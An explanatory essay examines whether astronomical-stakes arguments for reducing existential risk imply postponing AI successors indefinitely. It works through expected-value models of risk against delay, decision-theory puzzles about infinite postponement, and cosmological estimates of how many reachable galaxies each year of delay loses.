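# Whether Astronomical-Stakes Arguments for Caution Imply Never Building AI Successors

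## The argument for caution and the worry about endless delay

Astronomical-stakes arguments hold that if life from Earth could one day spread across many galaxies and last for billions of years, then the worthwhile lives still to come vastly outnumber all the lives so far, and even a tiny change in the chance of reaching that future can matter more than almost anything else people do today. Philosophers have used this reasoning since the early 2000s to argue for caution with dangerous technologies. Applying it to an artificial intelligence able to take over from humanity raises a problem. Building such an AI would be risky, more preparation would presumably reduce the risk, and under this reasoning every reduction in risk is enormously important. On one reading, this implies that the preparation should never stop.

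### Successors, catastrophe and expected value

AI successors are artificial minds that take over from humanity as the main shapers of the future, and perhaps as its main inhabitants. The commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces the idea to Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994, who suggested that such a replacement could be good under certain conditions. The commentary responds to a more guarded proposal by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who want artificial successors as insurance in case runaway climate change or a pandemic wipes out humanity. Its main concern is that a world containing only machines without conscious experience might hold little of value, even if those machines greatly advanced science and culture.

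That doubt widens the range of things that could go wrong. Successors could kill everyone, but they could also take over peacefully and leave a future that is good for nobody. The term "existential catastrophe" covers both, since it means extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of what Earth-originating intelligent life could achieve. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts such catastrophes into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation at a low level of technology, an advanced civilisation that is irremediably flawed, and the later ruin of one that began well. He deliberately ties the concept to intelligent life from Earth and not to the species *Homo sapiens*, so under his definition the end of biological humanity does not count as an existential catastrophe if what follows is good enough. The concept's exact boundaries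 remain in dispute. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds it "not completely clear" what the concept means, and asks among other things whether the loss is of potential or of expected value.

Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that a good future is worth 1,000 units and a catastrophe is worth nothing. A fast plan with a 90 percent chance of the good future has an expected value of 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. A slower plan raises the chance to 92 percent, but the delay reduces the good future's value to 990. Its expected value is 0.92 × 990, or about 911, so the slower plan is better. Most of the reasoning about AI successors and delay makes the same kind of comparison, with larger values and smaller percentages.

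The value of the future depends on how one values lives that do not exist yet. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, no matter who has it or when. Bostrom's working assumptions in 2013 are much the same: two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and a life counts equally whether it happens now or in a million years, and whether or not the person already exists. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, there would be room for at least 10^16 more human lives of normal length, even without space travel. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save a hundred million lives in expectation.

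### From haste to safety

The founding text on delay is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper about technological development in general. Bostrom begins by observing that stars are already burning with nobody there to use their energy, then asks how many lives that energy could have supported.

Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations per second, using technology that others had already argued in some detail was feasible. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so each star could run about 10^25 minds at once, and the supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts roughly a century, each century of delay forgoes about 10^38 lives, which Bostrom converts to about 10^29 lives per second. He gives a second estimate for readers who doubt that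 software can have experiences. Ten billion biological humans around each star would make 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay would still forgo more than 10^13 (ten trillion) lives. The exact figures matter little to his argument, which requires only that they be huge.

On the total view, this looks like a case for haste. Anyone who brought the settlement of space forward by one second would do more good than nearly any charity could. By this reasoning, engineers and investors should hurry, and so should anyone who can speed up economic growth, since growth pays for technology.

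Bostrom sets out this case and then rejects it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically influence delays of only "years or decades", so starting the good future late would lose a tiny fraction of its total value. An existential catastrophe would lose all of it by preventing that future from ever beginning. He writes that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, and concludes that, for a standard utilitarian, maximising expected value amounts to "Minimize existential risk!" By 2013 he had softened this a little. He proposed maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb, and said that it has no absolute validity.

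The same point can be made in relative terms. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste* uses a rough estimate from Paul Christiano. The cosmos is about ten billion years old, so its usable resources probably don't decay by much more than one part in ten billion per year. A decade of delay would then lose about a billionth of the attainable value, while a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over that decade would lose a thousandth of it in expectation, a million times as much. The entry recommends using "astronomical waste" for the loss from starting late and "astronomical stakes" for the loss from never realizing that value.

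### The exchange rate between risk and delay

Bostrom gives a figure of 10 million years without showing a derivation. A very simple model reproduces it and shows what it depends on.

Assume that the settlement of space has to wait for AI successors. Let V be the value of the future if people build the successors now and all goes well. Let r be the building risk, the probability that building them at a given date ends in existential catastrophe, and count a catastrophe as worth zero. Let c be the cosmic loss rate, the fraction of the future's attainable value that each year of delay loses. Building now has an expected value of

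(1 − r) V.

Now suppose that people wait T years, and that safety work during the wait lowers the building risk by an amount d. The chance of success rises to 1 − r + d and the prize shrinks by cT, so that waiting has an expected value of

(1 − r + d)(1 − cT) V.

Waiting is better whenever the second quantity exceeds the first, which works out as

T < d / [c (1 − r + d)].

When the building risk is low, the bracketed term is close to c and the rule reduces to T < d/c, so a cut of d in building risk is worth roughly d/c years of delay. The acceptable wait is longer when the building risk is high. At r = 50 percent, a cut of one percentage point is worth nearly twice as many years as d/c, because delay can only take away a future that people had an even chance of losing anyway.

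V has dropped out of the inequality, so the enormous population figures have no bearing on how long to wait, though they do explain why a total utilitarian should care more about existential risk than about ordinary good causes. Whether the future holds 10^16 lives or 10^50, delay and catastrophe both reduce the same total, and only the proportion each removes matters. Doubting the figure of 10^29 lives per second therefore gives no reason, so far, to reject the 10-million-year delay.

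The proportions depend on how long the future lasts. Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, treats the value of the future as the area under a curve that tracks how well things are going at each moment. If the curve is roughly flat once space settlement is under way and stops at a fixed date D years from now, then starting one year late loses 1/D of the total value, so the loss rate c is 1/D. For a future of a billion years, the loss rate is one in a billion, and reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of 0.01 ÷ 0.000000001 = 10 million years. Bostrom writes of *over* 10 million years, so he must have in mind a loss rate of at most about one in a billion.

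The rate depends on the duration assumed, and *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) lists several candidates: a little over 200,000 years if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, about a billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and trillions of years until ordinary star formation ends. The table applies d/c to each, using one trillion years for the last.

| Length of the future | Loss rate c | Cut of 1 percentage point | Cut of one in a million | Cut of one in a billion |
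|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 5 in a million | 2,000 years | about 10 weeks | under 2 hours |
| 1 billion years | 1 in a billion | 10 million years | 1,000 years | 1 year |
| 1 trillion years | 1 in a trillion | 10 billion years | 1 million years | 1,000 years |

The middle row is Bostrom's. Even in the top row, where the future is far too short for any galactic civilisation, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify waiting two thousand years.

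All of these figures rest on the assumption that something outside human control fixes the end date. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) shows how much this assumption matters. If the sun or some natural catastrophe ends civilisation, a year gained at the start is a year gained overall. But a civilisation might instead end a certain number of years after some fatal invention, or collapse under accumulated bureaucracy, and in that case faster progress only brings the end forward. By the same reasoning, a delay would push the end back by as much as it pushes back the beginning. Waiting would then lose nothing, c would be zero, and a cut in risk could justify a delay of any length.

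### The worry

Bostrom was writing about delays of years or decades, but his arithmetic has no such limit. The worry is that somebody might keep applying it to justify delaying AI successors forever.

1. However low the building risk already is, more waiting can always lower it a little further.
2. Any cut in the building risk, however small, is worth more than the delay needed to get it.
3. If waiting is worth more than building, it is right to wait.
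4. So at every date it is right to wait.
5. So nobody ever builds the AI successors.

Bostrom's own account of risk gives some support to the claim that the risk can always be cut further. Suppose that after long study engineers put the risk of building at one in a million. Bostrom pointed out in 2013 that the probability of a hidden flaw in such an analysis may easily be much greater than the tiny probability it yields, so most of the real risk lies in the possibility that the experts have made a mistake. Another year of checking would presumably make a mistake somewhat less likely, as would the year after that, and it is hard to name a date when nobody could find anything left to check.

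The claim that any cut in risk outweighs the delay needed to achieve it also sounds like Bostrom. He wrote that if our actions have "even the slightest effect" on the probability of eventual colonisation, this will outweigh their effect on its timing. Taken literally, that is stronger than his numbers allow. At a loss rate of one in a billion per year, a cut of one in a billion makes up for only one year of delay, so if it takes a decade to achieve, the delay loses more than the cut gains. The numbers support the weaker claim that another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the building risk by more than about c. But one in a billion per year is such a low threshold that a research programme could meet it for centuries while making almost no headway.

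In later debates about pausing AI development, critics of a long pause have quoted the 10-million-year figure and asked how many people believe it literally. Smaller cases may be a better test of intuition. Plenty of people would reject a five-year delay that lowered the building risk by 0.001 of a percentage point but also held back cures for cancer and dementia by five years. On Bostrom's figures, the same cut in risk is worth a delay of up to 10,000 years.

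Bostrom repeats the result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he sums up the 2003 paper as showing that very long delays "can theoretically be impersonally optimal" if they lower existential risk. "Impersonally" here means counting possible future generations as well as people alive now. The 2026 paper considers only existing people and leaves the impersonal question for later work, which "might never get done", according to a note at the top of the forum version. Few people defend delaying forever. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI with no expiry date, seem, by Bostrom's account, to favour building superintelligence eventually, after some very long delay.

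The inference might fail in several places. Each wait that the argument recommends is finite and has a purpose, but an endless series of waits may have none, so "wait" at every date may not imply "never". The loss rate is partly a question for astronomers and need not stay the same over millions of years. The simple model also leaves out the background risk h, the yearly probability of existential catastrophe from other causes before people build the successors. It therefore ignores the chance that a civilisation planning to wait ten million years won't survive that long. Safety research may also have diminishing returns. The first decade could lower the building risk a great deal and the thousandth hardly at all, while each year of delay loses about the same amount of value.

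The moral assumptions can also be challenged. On a person-affecting view, what matters is the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom conceded in 2003 that someone who holds this view has to weigh safety against speed, because people alive today may die before the benefits arrive. A long wait would also be politically difficult, because governments would have to enforce it, and the institutions they set up to do so might not give up control when the time came to build.

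The last difficulty is that waiting forever to avoid an existential catastrophe might itself bring one about. Bostrom lists permanent stagnation as one of four classes of existential catastrophe. In this class, humanity survives but never comes close to the technology it could have had, and one of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A world that never builds AI successors may belong in the same class.

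## Whether worthwhile delays add up to never

The five-step argument ends with nobody ever building AI successors, but its steps do not show that never building would be best, whatever the facts about risk turn out to be. Even if every date for building has a better date after it, never building may still be worse than building on any of those dates. This is clearest if we suppose that waiting has no downside.

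### When waiting is free

If the cosmic loss rate c and the background risk h are both zero, building after a wait of T years is worth 1 − r(T) in units of V, where r(T) is the risk from building at that point. If that risk starts at 10 percent and halves every century, building now is worth 0.9, building in a century 0.95, in two centuries 0.975, and in a thousand years about 0.9999. A later date is always better, so there is no best date.

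Never building is worth 0 in this model, which is worse than building today, because the model assumes that space can't be settled until the successors exist. Even if humanity could do fairly well on its own, and a future without successors were worth 97 percent of V, building them after two centuries would still be better. Never building is best only if a future without successors is worth at least V, and in that case the argument for it doesn't depend on the value of delay.

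Even if for every date some other option is better, it is a mistake to infer that a single option is better than all the dates. In the same way, every whole number has a larger one after it, but no whole number is larger than all the rest.

The same gap can be described mathematically. As T grows, the plans "wait a century", "wait a millennium" and so on approach "wait forever", and their value, 1 − r(T), approaches 1. Waiting forever has a value of 0, but this is consistent because the value of the limiting plan need not equal the limit of the plans' values. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this "discontinuity at infinity". It arises when plausible principles seem to approve each of an infinite sequence of choices, but the sequence converges on a choice worth far less than the value the earlier choices were approaching.

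That clears up the logic, but in practice people who did what looked better at every date would still end up with nothing. Philosophers and economists have found the same problem in several other settings.

### Wine, trusts and the postponed splurge

The shortest version is a 1983 puzzle by the philosopher John Pollock, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever. Pollock asks when we should drink it. Opening the bottle always means giving up a better drink later, but someone who always waits for the better drink never has any. The AI case has the same structure, except that the benefit of waiting is limited because the risk from building cannot fall below zero, whereas Pollock mentions no limit on how good the wine can get. Once the risk is down to one in a million, all further delay can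 add at most a millionth of V in total.

Landesman's *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (1995) applies the puzzle to doing good. If a trust's money grows somewhat faster than famine and poverty do, its trustees can always relieve more misery by paying out later. An altruist who wants to do the most good then faces "an infinite series of ever-better options, but no best choice." A later forum post, *The philanthropist's paradox*, gives a numerical example. If a fund doubles every 50 years, it can do 16 times as much good after 200 years. In the post, a donor tells the executors to keep investing until the money will do as much good as possible, and they never spend it.

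The trust resembles the AI case more closely than the wine does, because one generation starts the wait and has to rely on later ones to finish it. But the fund grows during the wait, whereas delaying AI successors doesn't add to the stars and galaxies available and only improves the odds of using them well.

Economists met this problem when they asked how much a country should save. Investing now allows more consumption later, and if the population keeps growing, a later splurge can benefit more people. Delaying the splurge a little longer is always better, so in the limit the country saves everything and never enjoys it. Tjalling Koopmans, whose work on the subject includes *Objectives, Constraints and Outcomes in Optimal Growth Models* (1966), called this the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. The paradox is partly mathematical. *Study week on the econometric approach to development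 planning*, a volume from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, reports his finding that over an endless horizon, some discount rates (the yearly percentages by which a planner marks down later well-being) leave no utility function to maximise. Planners can avoid the paradox by discounting the future heavily enough, but the total view rules that out.

Moller (2006), in *Should we let people starve*, asks whether donors should hold back aid because money grows and the cost of saving a life falls. He notices that his argument seems to justify holding it back indefinitely, and gives several reasons why it might not. Easily preventable deaths may largely disappear within a few centuries, which would leave no use for the money. A trust set to pay out in a thousand years may never reach anyone in need. And a cautious donor may prefer saving 100 people for certain to a 50 percent chance of saving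 201. Moller grants that indefinite delay might still, in principle, be the most plausible consequence.

Moller's first two reasons carry over to some extent. In both, waiting has a downside, because either the gain runs out or something goes wrong before the end. But caution supports waiting in the AI case. Moller's cautious donor gives now because that is the safe choice, whereas building AI successors now is the gamble.

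### Somebody has to end the wait

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) is the most thorough treatment of such puzzles. In its best-known case, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Satan asks her to consider one piece at a time. If she takes finitely many of the other pieces, adding piece 1 gives her more apple and doesn't get her expelled. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled anyway, and piece 1 still gives her more apple. So she should take piece 1, and the same reasoning applies to every other piece.

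Decision theorists say that taking a piece *dominates* refusing it, because taking it is better whatever else Eve does. With finitely many options, the best overall choice includes every dominant part. If one pair of trousers goes better than any other with every possible combination of shirt and shoes, the best outfit includes that pair. But the proof assumes that a best overall choice exists, and with infinitely many options there may not be one. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases rationality does not require people to choose their dominant options. If Eve has to settle all her choices at once, she can take a large finite number of pieces.

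Delaying AI successors seems to have the same structure, with an extra year in place of an extra piece. But waiting another year does not dominate building, because the value of waiting depends entirely on what people do afterwards. Making building less risky is worth something only if somebody eventually builds. If everyone after us were going to wait forever, we would gain nothing by waiting another year, and we should build now.

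A closer match is another of the paper's puzzles, in which God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven for each day he first spends in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. Each evening God repeats the offer and the man accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues say his mistake is considering each offer without asking which later offers he will accept. The five-step argument contains the same mistake. Waiting at a given date is right only if the wait is likely to end, and the argument's conclusion is that it never ends. Anyone who believed that conclusion would have to give up the earlier claim that waiting is right at every date.

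Suppose that the risk of building today is r, and that if people wait, there is a probability p that nobody ever builds. If success is worth 1, building now is worth 1 − r, and waiting is worth at most 1 − p, even if it eventually removes the whole risk. So waiting can be better only if p is smaller than r, which means that the acceptable chance of never building shrinks as building gets safer. If the risk is 10 percent, people can accept nearly a one-in-ten chance that nobody ever builds. If it is one in a million, they need to be more than 99.9999 percent sure that somebody eventually will.

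The longer a society postpones building, the more likely it becomes that it never will. Bartha and colleagues make this point about Eve. If she starts with some small probability of taking every piece, each piece she takes raises that probability, until refusing the next one looks better. Suppose a society starts with a 1 percent chance of never building, and otherwise has an even chance of building in each century. After two centuries of waiting, the probability that it will never build has risen to almost 4 percent. In the example where the risk from building starts at 10 percent and halves every century, that risk is by then 2.5 percent, which is lower than the chance of never building. The generation alive then should build, even though the delay itself loses nothing and the risk is still falling. These numbers are only illustrative, and someone who starts by giving endless waiting zero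 probability will never revise that upwards, though it would be odd to be so certain.

### Choosing a date when no date is best

None of this determines when to build. One popular answer is to settle for a date that is good enough, which philosophers call satisficing. This suits the AI case fairly well, because the possible gains have a ceiling. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine God letting someone choose any finite lifespan. If longer life is always better but the benefit approaches a fixed maximum, they suggest choosing a very long lifespan, since that gets close to the maximum. For AI successors, the equivalent is to wait until the remaining risk is tiny and then build.

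Whoever sets the threshold decides how tiny the risk must be, and here the size of the future matters again. V dropped out of the comparison between risk and delay when delay did harm of its own. If waiting does no harm, nothing offsets the loss from stopping early. Bostrom estimated that there could be 10^16 future lives even if people never leave Earth. Stopping at a risk of one in a million would forgo ten billion of those lives in expectation, for no benefit except settling the matter. A total utilitarian may find it hard to accept that risk as low enough.

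Whether anybody really satisfices is also disputed. *We Are Optimizers* argues that the usual defences of satisficing are really defences of getting the best. A house seller who accepts a decent offer instead of holding out may be saving time for something more valuable, which is just optimising with more things counted. A genuine satisficer would stop even if the time saved had no other use, and it is hard to say why that would be sensible. But the objection has less force when there is no best option. The seller turns down a better price that is available, whereas someone choosing among endlessly improving dates will turn down a better one whatever they do, so they can't be at fault merely for that.

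Another answer is for Eve to bind herself irrevocably to a plan, such as eating the first million pieces and no more. She still has no best plan, because a million and one would be better, but any finite plan keeps her in the Garden. If she can't bind herself, declaring the plan at the start doesn't help. After the millionth piece she can go back on it, and she has a good reason to, since one more piece would be better.

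Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if Eve can't bind herself and is certain that her present choices do not influence her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece and lose the Garden. They hold that such people have done nothing irrational and suffer because they lack the power to bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, challenges this defence of the decision rule. The defence assumes that leading people to disaster doesn't count against a rule if the disaster strikes only those who can't bind themselves. Meacham argues that this assumption has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it.

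To make their verdict easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues hand Eve's decisions to an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect the others and does Eve no good by turning down piece 37, since she will be expelled anyway if the rest say yes. Successive generations deciding about AI look similar, but any one of them can end the wait for everybody by building, without binding or coordinating with the others. A generation that expects all its descendants to keep delaying needs only a reason to think that leaving the job to them is worse than doing it now, and the arithmetic about p and r provides one.

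Small lapses also have opposite effects in the two cases. A note in the paper credits Jamie Dreier with observing that Eve's commitment has to be extremely robust. If she resolves to take no more pieces but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of weakening at each one, she is certain to take infinitely many. A society committed to waiting, with the same chance of weakening each year, is certain to build eventually, after ten million years on average. It would wait forever only if its discipline were perfect or something made building impossible.

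Bartha and colleagues consider a subtler way for Eve to reach a plan without binding herself. She estimates how likely she is to take each piece given that she took the ones before it, works out what the estimates imply about her best choice, and revises them in that direction until they stop changing. Bartha and colleagues prove that the only stable results are those in which every probability is 0 or 1, so deliberation can give her a definite plan. But any definite plan is stable, including the plan of taking every piece, so the procedure doesn't guide her away from disaster. They conclude that if such solutions fail, so does the "money pump" argument, a standard argument in decision theory. According to that argument, circular preferences are irrational because a trader could exploit them for a sure profit. But a trader could also exploit Eve, whose preferences aren't circular or obviously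 defective in any other way.

The remaining proposal is to judge whole plans rather than individual steps. "Always wait" is a terrible plan, so nobody should follow it, even if every step looks fine. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that people make decisions one at a time, and that a standard for whole plans would give them no motive when they make any particular decision. That seems right about Eve. But for AI successors, the value of waiting this year depends on what happens in later years, so evaluating that step properly requires considering the whole plan.

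### When waiting has a cost

The trouble over choosing a date depends on free waiting. Now put the cosmic loss rate c back in. As in the earlier model, building after T years is worth

(1 − r(T)) (1 − cT),

and building now is worth 1 − r(0). However well the safety work goes, the chance of success can't exceed 1, so building at T is worth at most 1 − cT. For the wait to be an improvement, this must be more than 1 − r(0), and therefore

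T < r(0) / c.

This applies the earlier exchange-rate rule to removing the entire risk. With a building risk of 10 percent and a loss rate of one in a billion a year, the limit on total delay is 0.1 ÷ 0.000000001, or 100 million years. After a delay of that length, even perfectly safe successors would produce only 90 percent of the original value, the same as the expected value of building now.

The limit on worthwhile delay still applies if the wait is split into small steps. If each date in a chain is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first, so the whole chain must fit within the limit. Infinitely many ever-shorter delays would also have to fit within it. If people make the decision once a year, they have only about 100 million dates to choose from. Because that number is finite, at least one date must be best, and the puzzles about endless improvement no longer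 apply.

The limit depends on the risk that people start with, here at the same loss rate.

| Building risk at the start | Upper limit on worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 500 million years |
| 10 percent | 100 million years |
| 1 percent | 10 million years |
| One in a million | 1,000 years |
| One in a billion | 1 year |

The table also shows how the longest worthwhile delay shrinks as a society reduces its risk. A society that has cut its risk from 10 percent to 1 percent should wait at most another 10 million years, and one that has reached one in a million should wait at most another thousand. Once the risk is below one in a billion, waiting another year isn't worthwhile even if it would remove all the remaining risk, so the second premise of the five-step argument fails for any delay of a year or more.

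These are upper limits, and the best date may come far sooner. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 10 percent and halves every century, the best time to build is when waiting another year would lower the risk by about one in a billion. That happens after roughly 1,940 years, when the risk is about one in seven million.

Bostrom's maxim "Minimize existential risk!" can make the wait look endless because it leaves out cT, the loss from delay. Someone who cared only about lowering the building risk would always prefer the later date. That loss is negligible for the short delays Bostrom had in mind, but over 100 million years it amounts to a tenth of all the value at stake.

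The proof relies on the losses continuing to mount. If each year destroyed a billionth of the remaining value, instead of a billionth of the original amount, the limit for a 10 percent risk would move only from 100 million to about 105 million years. But if delay could never destroy more than 5 percent of the future's value, a society facing a 10 percent risk could wait any length of time and still be better off, provided that it eventually got the risk low enough. Much of the trouble with free waiting would then return. A yearly chance of some other catastrophe would shorten the longest worthwhile wait, possibly by a great deal.

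### Waiting for better successors

People might also delay because they hope to build better successors. The ones they could build today might be safe but less happy or less wise than later designs. Let q(T) be the quality of successors built after T years, meaning the value they would get out of a given stock of resources, and count the best possible successors as 1. Leaving risk aside, building at T is worth q(T)(1 − cT), which is at most 1 − cT. The same proof then gives

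T < (1 − q(0)) / c.

If successors would realise 90 percent of what is possible, delaying to improve them is worthwhile for at most 100 million years, the same limit as for a 10 percent risk in building them. When quality and risk can both improve, the limit is [1 − q(0)(1 − r(0))] / c. If today's successors would achieve half of what is possible (q(0) = 0.5) and carry a 10 percent risk (r(0) = 0.1), the limit is 550 million years. It can never exceed 1/c, which is a billion years at this loss rate.

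The proof depends on quality having a ceiling. If quality could instead grow by 1 percent a year forever, the wait would still have to end in the simple model, where nothing is left to inherit after a billion years. But the best date would fall only about a century before then, so people would spend nearly the whole billion years perfecting their successors and hand them one ten-millionth of the original resources. If each year of delay used up only a billionth of what remained, some resources would always be left, quality would outrun the loss forever, and there would be no best date, as in EverBetter Wine. Picking a very distant date doesn't help, because there is no maximum value to approach. In such cases, Arntzenius and colleagues say, one can only rank the options against each other, and never building still ranks last.

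Quality probably has a ceiling. Growth of 1 percent a year for a billion years would multiply the value obtained from the same matter and energy by a number more than four million digits long. Such growth is not a sound basis for planning a delay, even if there is perhaps no proof that it is impossible.

### Losses too small to notice

If each year of delay loses something real and the gains from waiting are limited, there is a best date to stop waiting. People could still miss it, because at a loss rate of one in a billion, no single year of delay makes a noticeable difference. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, described a person in this position. He wears a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting for $10,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. But he can never turn it down, and the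 highest setting is agony. In Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), a popular retelling, the wearer is willing to pay any amount to be rid of it. He prefers to go on at every step, but at the end he has $10 million and wishes he had never started.

A hundred million years of delay could add up in the same way. Each year would lose an undetectable billionth of the future's value, and together they would permanently lose a tenth of it. But the self-torturer's preferences are circular. He prefers each setting to the one before it, yet prefers setting 0 to setting 1000. Expected values are numbers, so they can't be ranked in a circle. If the last date is worse than the first in expected value, some particular year of waiting made things worse.

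The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2011) argues that something similar must be true of the self-torturer. If every pair of neighbouring settings felt identical, then 0 and 1000 would feel identical too, which they plainly don't. So some neighbouring settings must feel different even though he can't tell them apart, and it makes sense to ask which outcome is in fact best for him. *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010), which discusses the self-torturer as a model of imprudent delay, instead holds that circular preferences, and choices based on them, aren't irrational. That might excuse an ordinary procrastinator, but it doesn't help anyone who defends delay on the total view, because that defence starts from sums of well-being.

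Quinn advises picking an acceptable stopping point early and sticking to it. This conflicts with the common theory that a rational person never gives up something he would prefer to have, all things considered, since the person turning the dial will always prefer one more setting. White (2017) thinks it is clear enough that he should turn the dial a few times, take the money, and stop well before regretting it. Explaining why is harder, and White has to defend his own solution, "hypothetical-plan" reasoning, against the charge that it is ad hoc. A society that sets a date for building AI successors doesn't face this conflict between plan and preference, because once the best date arrives, another year of waiting is worse. Its difficulty is measurement, since nobody could estimate the risk of building to within one part in a billion.

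Building later than the best date loses little, at least while background risk is zero. In the example where the risk halves every century, building a thousand years too late loses slightly less than a millionth of the future's value, while building a thousand years too early loses well over a hundred times as much.

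## What cosmic expansion costs those who wait

The loss rate used so far, one in a billion a year, was based on an assumption about how long the future will last. Astronomy offers firmer evidence. The expansion of space is accelerating, so each year some galaxies pass permanently out of reach of anyone setting out from Earth. The fraction of reachable galaxies lost each year gives an estimate of c.

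### Why galaxies pass out of reach

Gravity binds the Milky Way to the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group, and these will stay nearby. The distances between such groups keep growing, so a ship or a light ray heading for a galaxy outside the Local Group may never arrive.

Cosmologists describe such journeys in comoving distance, which is each galaxy's distance today, ignoring later expansion. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, expects cosmic distances to double every 12 billion years in the far future. Each doubling halves the comoving distance that light covers in a year. If the expansion already followed that pattern exactly, a light ray leaving now would cover about 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, then 2.2 billion, and so on. The total would approach 17.3 billion light years but never reach it.

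Cosmologists call this kind of limit the event horizon. A signal sent now will never reach anything beyond it. Ord's more exact calculation puts the horizon 16.5 billion light years away. He uses the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, which assumes that dark energy, the name for whatever makes the expansion of space accelerate, keeps the same density as space grows. He puts the measured amounts of matter, radiation and dark energy into the equation for the expansion and adds up light's progress numerically, which he says anyone could do on a spreadsheet.

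Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those we can currently observe, lie inside the horizon, meaning that a signal sent now can still reach them. They include galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light years away, which are already receding faster than light. Davis (2026), in *The Expanding Universe*, identifies the galaxies crossing the horizon today as those whose light reaches us stretched to about 2.8 times its original wavelength. That light left them billions of years ago, and we will never see them as they are now.

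The reachable universe is the part that a spacecraft leaving now could ever reach. It is smaller than the region inside the event horizon because ships travel more slowly than light. A ship that maintains 10 percent of light speed gets a tenth as far as light, so it can reach only a thousandth of the volume.

### One part in five billion

The horizon is closing in by about one light year per year in comoving distance. A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius R, so shrinking the radius by one light year removes about 3/R of the volume. With R at 16.5 billion light years, the yearly loss is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord gives as about one in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year.

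The fraction is about the same for any speed between 2 and 100 percent of the speed of light. Slower ships can reach fewer galaxies, but a year's delay reduces that number by about the same proportion. So people can estimate c without knowing how fast their successors will travel.

At this loss rate, cutting the building risk by one percentage point justifies up to 0.01 × 5 billion = 50 million years of delay, five times Bostrom's figure. The longest worthwhile delay also rises fivefold, so a society facing a 10 percent building risk could wait at most 500 million years instead of 100 million. These calculations assume that the value of the future is proportional to the number of galaxies settled.

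The losses become severe over much longer periods. Ord calculates that a delay of 100 million years loses about 2 percent of the reachable galaxies, a billion years about 20 percent, and 10 billion years about 80 percent. After roughly 150 billion years, nobody will be able to leave the Local Group, so only its 55 galaxies will still be reachable, out of the original 20 billion. For ships limited to 2 percent of light speed, this will happen in about 80 billion years.

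The proof that worthwhile delay has a limit assumes that losses keep growing, and they do until less than three billionths of the galaxies are left. An endless series of delays could therefore be better than building now only if building now had less than about a three-in-a-billion chance of success. Even the galaxies that remain, those of the Local Group, will not stay useful forever, because star formation will eventually end there too.

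### Arriving after the stars have burned

Counting galaxies gives a late arrival the same value as an early one. That would be wrong if successors lived entirely on starlight, because they could never recover the light emitted before they arrived.

Suppose starlight is their only resource and it runs out at a fixed date. The number of galaxies in use grows with the cube of the time since departure, so the total light collected grows with the fourth power. Ord roughly estimates the yearly loss in this case at 4/R, or about one part in 4 billion, instead of 3/R. The difference is small because most of the loss still comes from the late start on the outermost galaxies.

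If successors can also use the matter in stars, unused starlight would account for very little of the loss from delay. Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light. Dropping matter into a black hole can turn 5.7 percent of it into light, though doing this deliberately would be a formidable engineering task. Even if stars gave off all their light within ten billion years, they would lose on average less than one part in ten trillion of their mass each year.

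### Whether anyone could settle so much

These galaxies count as a loss only if somebody could have reached them. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argues that a civilisation able to travel between stars could fairly easily launch probes to every reachable galaxy.

Their plan begins with machines that dismantle the planet Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. The first collectors power the construction of more, so the work speeds up and takes about 31 years. The swarm then powers launchers that fire small probes directly at distant galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from local material. After landing, the machine builds the equipment to settle the rest of that galaxy. Most of a probe's mass at launch is fuel for slowing down on arrival, so the type of rocket largely determines the probe's speed.

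| Rocket used to slow down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50 percent | 35 tonnes | 116 million |
| Nuclear fusion | 80 percent | 15 tonnes | 762 million |
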